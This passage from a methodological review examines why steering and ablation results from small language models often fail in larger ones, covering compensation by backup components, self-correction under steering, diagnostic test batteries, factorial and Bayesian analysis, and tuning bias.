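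Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, identified the training examples that contributed most to forming an induction head, then retrained small Pythia models with those examples removed or repeated. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads' induction scores shifted by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened while others strengthened. One head's score fell by 0.26 and it stopped behaving like an induction head, and other heads apparently took over its role.

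If this happens generally, an intervention on training data that suppresses a mechanism in a tiny model could just move it to other heads in a larger one. But Chen and colleagues call it a preliminary observation and leave the explanation open. The larger model has 144 heads and the smaller one 24, so an induction head could form in many more places in the larger model. Retraining with a new random seed can also change which heads perform which roles, and a change in the data may do the same without any compensation. Comparing ordinary retrained copies at each size would show how much the scores vary without the intervention.

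### Recovery during generation

A model can also recover from activation steering partway through an answer, because it writes one token at a time and each new token depends on the ones before it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models everyday questions, such as how to add fractions, while steering them toward an unrelated topic. Occasionally a model went off topic, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and started again while the steering continued.

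The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. For each latent, McKenzie and colleagues looked for the steering strength at which a model's first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average, with another language model as the judge. The judge also split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over.

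Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of the 4,877. Such improvement occurred in less than 1% of steered responses from each of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of the models started over in 7,892 responses.

Calibration makes the comparison fairer, but it also hides any compensation that happens before the model writes anything. If a large model cancelled half of every vector, calibration would raise the strength until its first attempts were as bad as the small model's. The recovery rate therefore measures only what happens after the answer has gone wrong.

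McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model has to detect the steering itself in order to start over. They had the 70-billion-parameter model continue the beginnings of off-topic answers without steering. It started over in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on the same questions, it started over in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of the restarts helped. So the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and steering hinders recovery.

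It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a restart. McKenzie and colleagues scored what the model wrote under steering in 447 cases of recovery. The average score was 8.7 with no helpful text before it, and 30.4 when they first inserted on-topic text of the same length as the corrected part. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement and something else accounts for the rest. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from selection, because they chose cases in which the restart had improved the answer, while the other continuations were new and could fail.

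They also looked for latents that contribute to recovery by comparing answers paired with their own questions to answers paired with the wrong ones, and found 26 whose activity differed. Setting these to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random latents with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%. This is reasonable evidence that the 26 latents play a part, though almost three-quarters of the recoveries remained. A repeat on 20 new questions was too small to confirm the result, with 12 recoveries in 239 responses before the ablation and 9 in 238 after it.

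It isn't clear that size explains why the 70-billion-parameter model recovers more often. McKenzie and colleagues steered it at 41% of its depth and the other models at 48% to 62%. They chose the earlier layer partly because recoveries there were easier to interpret, and they suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to correct the disturbance. Depth may not be the whole explanation, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, steered at 48%, hardly ever recovered. But Gemma comes from another family, and McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training.

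Prompting and training affect self-correction. Prompting the 70-billion-parameter model to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised its successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on invented examples of self-correction made it start over more often, although its restarts were no more likely to succeed. Training may also affect how strongly a model responds to steering. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, steering changed a Llama model's rate of tempting wrong answers by 37.5 percentage points, but the rate for R1-Distill, a model trained for reasoning, varied by only 5 points, with no clear pattern. The steering may have been too weak for R1-Distill, because some related tests barely changed its predictions.

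A recovery rate of 3.8% is too low to explain a general failure of steering, because even if every recovery cancelled the steering completely, the average effect would fall by only a few percent. The rate leaves out cases where the model drifts back to the subject without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second automatic judge for these cases, but a human gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 for recovery to responses that the judge had rated 8 or more. A researcher who suspects silent recovery could have people score the beginning and end of each response separately, without telling them which responses came from the steered model.

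### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would need models of several sizes from one family, with the same data, attention design and training procedure at every size, and several random seeds per size. It would also need two versions of this series, one trained on the same number of tokens for every model and one on the same number of tokens per parameter. Otherwise the objection to the Pythia result would apply here too.

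At each size, the researchers would find the mechanism afresh and weaken it in steps, as Ahmad and colleagues did with single neurons. They would then compare the models at equal direct damage D and calculate

A = (D − H) / D

where H is the loss that reaches the output and A the share that the model absorbs. In Gupta and colleagues' data, A is about 1.1 at 410 million parameters and 0.24 at 12 billion. Steering needs a different measurement, because much of its intended effect passes through later layers. There, the researchers could match the relative strength, check the side effects on neutral text, and measure how far the mediator has moved just after the intervention, near the output, and again later in the response.

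The increase in A would have to be large to explain a typical failed transfer. If the small model absorbs 40% of an ablation's direct effect, 60% gets through. For compensation alone to cut the large model's response to a quarter of that, A would have to rise from 0.4 to 0.85, letting only 15% through. The increase would also have to exceed the variation between same-size models trained from different seeds. It would have to appear on several behaviours too, because copy suppression may matter much less outside tasks that involve copying.

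Part of this is possible with existing models. The Pythia models have been retrained with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, so researchers could measure how much A varies between seeds before anyone trains a new large model.

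## Combining the tests into a diagnosis

No single test can identify the cause of a failed transfer, because each of the four causes would produce some of the same results as another. Five tests together can narrow it down much further. The table shows the result to expect from each cause acting alone, assuming the researcher has re-derived the intervention in the large model and confirmed that there is a failure to explain. The *mediator check* measures how far the intervention moves the mediator and how much the behaviour then changes.

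| Cause | Same-size control | Strength and site sweep | Mediator check | Freezing or joint ablation | Independent rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanation | Often fails | Usually low throughout | Mediator moves, but behaviour doesn't depend on it in either model | No recovery; removing all the named parts does little | Finds a mechanism that the small model turns out to use too |
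| Different mechanism | Works | Low throughout | Mediator matters only in the small model, or is missing from the large one | No recovery; removing all the named parts does little | Finds a mechanism that the small model lacks or hardly uses |
| Wrong strength or site | Works | Full effect at another setting | Mediator barely moves at the copied setting | Little change | Finds the same mechanism |
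| Compensation | Works | More effect at higher strength | Mediator moves, but its effect fades in later layers | Freezing restores the effect; joint ablation does more damage than separate ablations added up | Finds the same mechanism, plus backups |

### Predictions that two causes share

Raising the strength helps if the intervention was too weak, but it can also help if the large model compensates. If compensation cancels a fixed share of the effect, the rest still grows with strength. A strong intervention can also stop a model from recovering. When McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B at ten strengths, it started over most often just below the strength at which its first attempts scored 30 out of 100. At higher strengths, its text became repetitive and it recovered less often.

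The mediator check separates these two causes. If the mediator, measured just after the intervention, moves less than it did in the small model, the dose was too weak. If it moves as far but the behaviour still changes less, the researcher should keep the intervention at the same strength and freeze the suspected components.

This comparison needs a unit that means the same thing in both models, which relative strength doesn't guarantee. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) takes its unit from the model itself by measuring how much an activation changes between a prompt with correct examples and one with shuffled examples, then steers by that amount.

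A flat sweep could mean that the explanation was wrong or that the mechanism has changed. The same-size control usually distinguishes these cases, but a wrong explanation can pass it if the intervention works in every retrained copy by a route that bypasses the supposed mediator. The researcher can check for this in the small model by changing the mediator in another way, such as patching in its value from a different prompt. If the behaviour stays the same, the explanation was wrong, and the two models may not differ.

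Removing one component has little effect if the large model no longer uses it or if other components can replace it. Joint ablation distinguishes these cases only if the researcher removes the right components, and freezing depends on the same choice. After removing the name movers from GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads that now mattered most, and the margin fell by only 0.03 logits. When they froze the eight heads whose importance had grown most, it fell by 0.90. A researcher who tried only the first set would have concluded that the model doesn't compensate.

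Independent rediscovery can also find a mechanism that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper lists many methods that produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A new mechanism in the large model is more convincing if the same search finds nothing comparable in a copy of the model with randomised weights.

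### A real case: Phi-4

Agarwal and colleagues ran most of these tests on Phi-4, the model whose sign errors they could hardly change by steering. As part of the tests, they searched each model separately for the responsible layers. At the highest of the three standard strengths, subtracting the "minus" direction flipped 6 of 173 wrong minus signs on determinants. When they set the strength separately for each case, about half flipped.

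The intervention fails partly because the dose is too small for Phi-4. On determinants, the wrong sign's logit in Phi-4 exceeds the right sign's by a median of 17.8, several times the gap in the other models, so a push that would flip the sign in those models only narrows the gap in Phi-4.

Agarwal and colleagues also blame redundancy, because about 15 late MLP layers contribute to the sign. Their ablations cast doubt on whether redundancy fully explains the failure. Replacing the outputs of the top fifteen layers with averages lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits, though removing every copy of a redundant mechanism should remove most of its effect. Subtracting the direction and also switching off some attention heads lowered the lead much more. Attention may therefore carry part of the sign, even though switching off heads one at a time lowered the lead by at most 0.46 logits. Other components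 may also have changed their outputs in response to the ablations. Freezing could test that, but they did not try it.

Joint ablation alone can mislead, as the result for Mistral shows. Removing the sign direction from all five chosen layers at once had almost no effect, as in Phi-4, but steering flipped 69 of Mistral's 91 wrong minus signs on integrals.

### The cheapest tests first

Running a transformer takes roughly 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes roughly 6. One run of a 70-billion-parameter model therefore costs as much as 70 runs of a 1-billion one, so it pays to do as much as possible in the small model. A sensible order is:

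1. **Mediator check.** This takes a few hundred prompts, run with and without the intervention, and no text generation. If the mediator hasn't moved, there is no point in looking for compensation yet.
2. **Same-size control.** Testing fourteen retrained 1-billion-parameter copies costs a fifth as much as testing the 70-billion model once.
3. **Strength and site sweep.** Each setting needs its own run of the large model, usually with generated text and a judge to score it.
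4. **Freezing or joint ablation.** The runs are short, but there may be thousands of candidates. The method Gong and colleagues use to shortlist backups takes two evaluations per candidate, or more than 10,000 for a model with 80 layers of 64 heads.
5. **Independent rediscovery.** This can take months of a researcher's time, whatever the compute costs.

The same-size control takes little compute only if someone has already trained the copies. Training one 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, almost 3,000 times as many as running the 70-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts of 300 tokens.

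The sweep can also be shortened. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, treat steering as a search over layers and coefficients, normally with 50 trials. They argue that many concepts that seem impossible to steer only need a longer search, because a fixed default setting misses the layers and strengths that work. Before steering, they measure how well the activation differences from many pairs of prompts agree in direction at each layer. Searching only the 15 layers with the best agreement reduced the trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by an average of 39.8% across three model families. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) instead reduces the amount of text generated, by predicting from the model's hidden states whether a steering attempt will succeed.

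### An invented example

Suppose a researcher adds a direction of length 1 to the residual stream to make a model write about some concept. The numbers in this example are invented. Each effect is a fraction of the natural difference, which is how much the behaviour differs between prompts with and without the concept.

In a 1-billion-parameter model, the residual stream has length 20 at the chosen layer. A coefficient of 8 gives a relative strength of 0.40 and an effect of 0.60. The researcher re-derives the direction in a 70-billion-parameter model using the same method and applies the same coefficient. That model's residual stream has length 100, so the relative strength is 0.08, and the effect is 0.04. To explain the shortfall of 0.56, the researcher makes three changes to the large-model experiment, keeping each one when adding the next.

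| Setting in the 70-billion model | Effect | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 8 | 0.04 | |
| Coefficient raised to 40 (relative strength 0.40) | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Layer chosen again | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Downstream components frozen | 0.50 | 0.26 |

By this estimate, strength accounts for 0.12 of the shortfall, site for 0.08 and the downstream response for 0.26. The remaining 0.10 is unexplained. The large model's direction may be worse, its mechanism may differ somewhat, or the researcher may have missed some of the compensating components.

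The 0.26 probably overstates the role of compensation, because it comes from freezing components only in the large model, and the small model is likely to compensate too. Suppose that freezing the corresponding components in the small model raises its effect from 0.60 to 0.75. Compensation then removes 20% of the effect in the small model and 52% in the large one. If it removed only 20% in the large model, the effect there would be 0.40 instead of 0.24. The extra compensation therefore explains 0.16 of the shortfall, and the unexplained part doubles to 0.20.

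### Why the shares depend on the order

The researcher could also have frozen the downstream components first, when the push was so weak that they had little to respond to. A *factorial design* tests every combination of the changes. Three changes make eight combinations, and the researcher already knows the effects of four.

| | Original layer | New layer |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 8 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
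| Coefficient 8, components frozen | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Coefficient 40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Coefficient 40, components frozen | 0.34 | 0.50 |

If the researcher freezes the components first, then changes the layer and raises the coefficient last, the gains are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.38. They still add up to 0.46, but strength now seems to explain most of the shortfall and compensation almost none of it. At the original layer, the interaction between strength and freezing is

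0.34 − 0.16 − 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.14

A researcher who makes the two changes one after the other will credit the second with any part of the gain that appears only when both are in place.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that activation patching has the same problem. A researcher can disrupt a component in a run on the original prompt, or restore its normal output in a run on an altered prompt. The two effects differ by an interaction of exactly this form. On one version of the name task in GPT-2 medium, the two methods' rankings of heads had a correlation of only 0.15. On subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by a single word, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996. The paper proves that the interaction disappears if the later layers respond linearly, and that smaller changes to the activations put a tighter limit on its size.

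Financial analysts face the same difficulty when they divide credit for a portfolio's performance among several factors. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an example where whichever of two factors comes first gets all the credit. The usual remedy, the Shapley value, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. In the invented example, this gives 0.24 to strength, 0.08 to site and 0.14 to the downstream response. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) points out that the work can grow quickly, because each extra factor doubles the number of combinations.

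The Shapley value removes the dependence on order, but it can hide a simple pattern, which here is that the effects multiply. Raising the coefficient makes the effect about 4 times as large, using the new layer about 1.5 times and freezing about twice, whatever else the researcher has changed. The order therefore hardly matters on a logarithmic scale, where raising the coefficient accounts for about 55% of the recovery. If the effects multiply, reporting these factors makes more sense than reporting shares of the shortfall.

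Factorial designs also need more data. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is √2 times that of a simple comparison with the same number of independent prompts per condition. Wu and colleagues' factorial test of steering used three prompts per concept instead of six. When they used relative strength and chose the setting on held-out concepts, the confidence interval for the trend with model size ran from −2.87 to +4.05, too wide to be much use.

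### Updating between causes

How much a failure counts against the small-model explanation depends on how sure the researcher is of everything else. Strevens (2001), in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, proposed a way to divide the blame. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives the resulting formula as

P(h | failure) = P(h) · (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h)·P(h))

where h is the explanation and a stands for all the other conditions together. It assumes that the failure bears on h only by showing that h and a can't both be true. With an 80% chance for each of the five conditions, P(a | h) is 41% and the formula gives the 70% found earlier. If tests of the other conditions have already raised P(a | h) to 90%, the same failure lowers the probability of h to 29%.

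To compare the causes with one another, the researcher can use likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a test result under one cause divided by its probability under another, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. In this second invented example, the researcher starts with a 40% probability for wrong strength or site, because that mistake is so easy to make, and 20% for each of the others. Three results then come in:

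- The same-size control works. This has a probability of 0.2 if the explanation was wrong and 0.9 otherwise.
- The sweep recovers less than half of the effect. This has a probability of 0.1 if the strength or site was wrong, 0.5 with compensation and 0.9 otherwise.
- Freezing restores most of the effect. This has a probability of 0.7 with compensation and 0.1 otherwise.

| Cause | Start | After control | After sweep | After freezing |
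|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanation | 20% | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| Different mechanism | 20% | 24% | 50% | 19% |
| Wrong strength or site | 40% | 47% | 11% | 4% |
| Compensation | 20% | 24% | 28% | 73% |

Before freezing, the odds of compensation against a different mechanism are 5 to 9. The freezing result multiplies them by 7, making them 35 to 9. But if freezing also restored the effect in 35% of cases where the mechanism had changed, the result would only double them, making them about even. Controls such as freezing random heads are worth running because they show how often the test gives a false alarm. Nobody seems to have measured error rates for the whole set of tests. One way would be to create failures deliberately in small models, for instance by using a coefficient known to be too low, and count how often each test identifies the cause.

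The calculation also assumes that the test results are independent given the cause, which may not be true. A poor direction in the large model could spoil both the sweep and the mediator check, and the researcher would then count one problem twice.

It also assumes a single cause, whereas the failure with the 70-billion-parameter model had at least three. When there may be several causes, it is better to estimate separately the probability that each one accounts for, say, at least a quarter of the shortfall. These probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. Causes can also hide each other. If both the strength and the layer are wrong, correcting either alone may do nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time would then wrongly rule out both.

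### Guarding against rescue by tuning

A researcher who keeps adjusting the intervention will often get it to work eventually, and may then conclude that the explanation was right all along. Gershman describes how the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice defended Newton's theory of gravity in a similar way. Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. He then explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. The two proposals looked equally reasonable until astronomers checked them independently. The claim that an intervention failed because it was applied at the wrong layer needs a similar check, such as testing the prediction that the mediator will move further at the new layer.

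Part of the danger is that the best of many settings can look effective by chance. Testing that setting on new prompts removes this selection bias. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) suggests that the bias is often small in practice. In its experiments, tuning models directly on their test data, with 30 random settings each, inflated their scores only slightly. But random search ignores earlier results, and someone who studies each result before choosing the next setting could introduce more bias.

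Testing on new prompts doesn't show that the chosen direction is special if almost any direction would work after enough tuning. To check for this, random directions can be given the same layers, strengths, number of trials and final test. A direction no better than random would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random ones. With 50 trials for each of the 20 directions, the comparison takes 1,000 trials, so it may be necessary to score token probabilities instead of generated text.

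Running the same number of trials doesn't always make two searches equally good. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) tuned AdamW over two ranges of settings, one inside the other. With 20 trials, the narrower range gave better results on every task. Steering searches have a similar problem when models differ in depth. With nine coefficients per layer, 50 trials cover 17% of the settings in a 32-layer model and 7% in an 80-layer one. Searching the same set of relative depths in both models is fairer.

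The researcher should also write down the predictions, the search budget and the result that would count against the explanation before seeing any data from the large model. Li and Sreedhar (2026) give an example in *Natural Ungrokking*. They trained an 11.5-million-parameter model that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and later lost the rule, and they predicted how edits to the training data would affect it. Each prediction could pass, fail or be unscoreable. One edit damaged unrelated abilities in two of three training runs, so they discarded its result even though it matched their prediction. Another prediction missed its threshold by 0.008, and they recorded it as a failure.

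An unscoreable category is useful in diagnosis too, for cases where the positive control fails in the large model.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that fixed numerical thresholds also stop researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. One of Agarwal and colleagues' predictions for Qwen failed at the layer they had specified but held one layer later, and they counted it as a miss. Researchers can treat the prediction at the later layer as a new hypothesis and test it on new data.

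### When the large model is closed or too expensive

Agarwal and colleagues also studied a Mistral model with 675 billion parameters, but the interventions would have taken too much compute, so they could only measure at which layer the model favoured the wrong sign most strongly. In 39 of 51 errors, this layer was in the last quarter, as in most of their smaller models. Since this location hadn't predicted whether steering would work in the smaller models, the result doesn't show whether steering would work in the Mistral model.

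With a closed model, outsiders usually see only the text and perhaps some token probabilities. They can still run the same-size control to find out whether the explanation was wrong. If the intervention consists of training examples and the developer offers fine-tuning, they can also vary the number of examples, which partly tests the strength. They can't freeze components or measure a mediator.

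Open models of intermediate size are the best substitute. The researcher can run all five tests at, say, 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters in one family, and record the best relative strength, the best relative depth and the share of the effect that each model absorbs. A steady trend gives a forecast for the large model. Li and Sreedhar used a behavioural version of this approach. After finding that a tiny model loses the pronoun rule, they predicted that among five public Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the smaller ones would lose it more completely. The rank correlation was 0.89, and the loss had disappeared by 410 million parameters. Their predictions of exact magnitudes were less accurate. A forecast may therefore get the direction right but the magnitude wrong, and it cannot rule out a change of mechanism above the size of the largest open model.

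Behavioural tests can provide some evidence about which mechanism a model uses if the candidates predict different mistakes. For example, a model that picks answers by their position in a list should cope with unfamiliar labels, while one that relies on the letters A to D should not. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several explanations can fit the same inputs and outputs equally well, so a matching pattern of mistakes is only weak evidence for a mechanism.

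A developer may agree to run an intervention on a closed model for an outside researcher. If the developer tries one setting and reports no effect, the cause could still be the wrong strength or site, a different mechanism, or compensation. A full sweep of strengths and sites that found no effect would largely rule out the first explanation. A different mechanism and strong compensation would still look alike from outside, because the behaviour stays the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer would have to freeze or remove several components at once.
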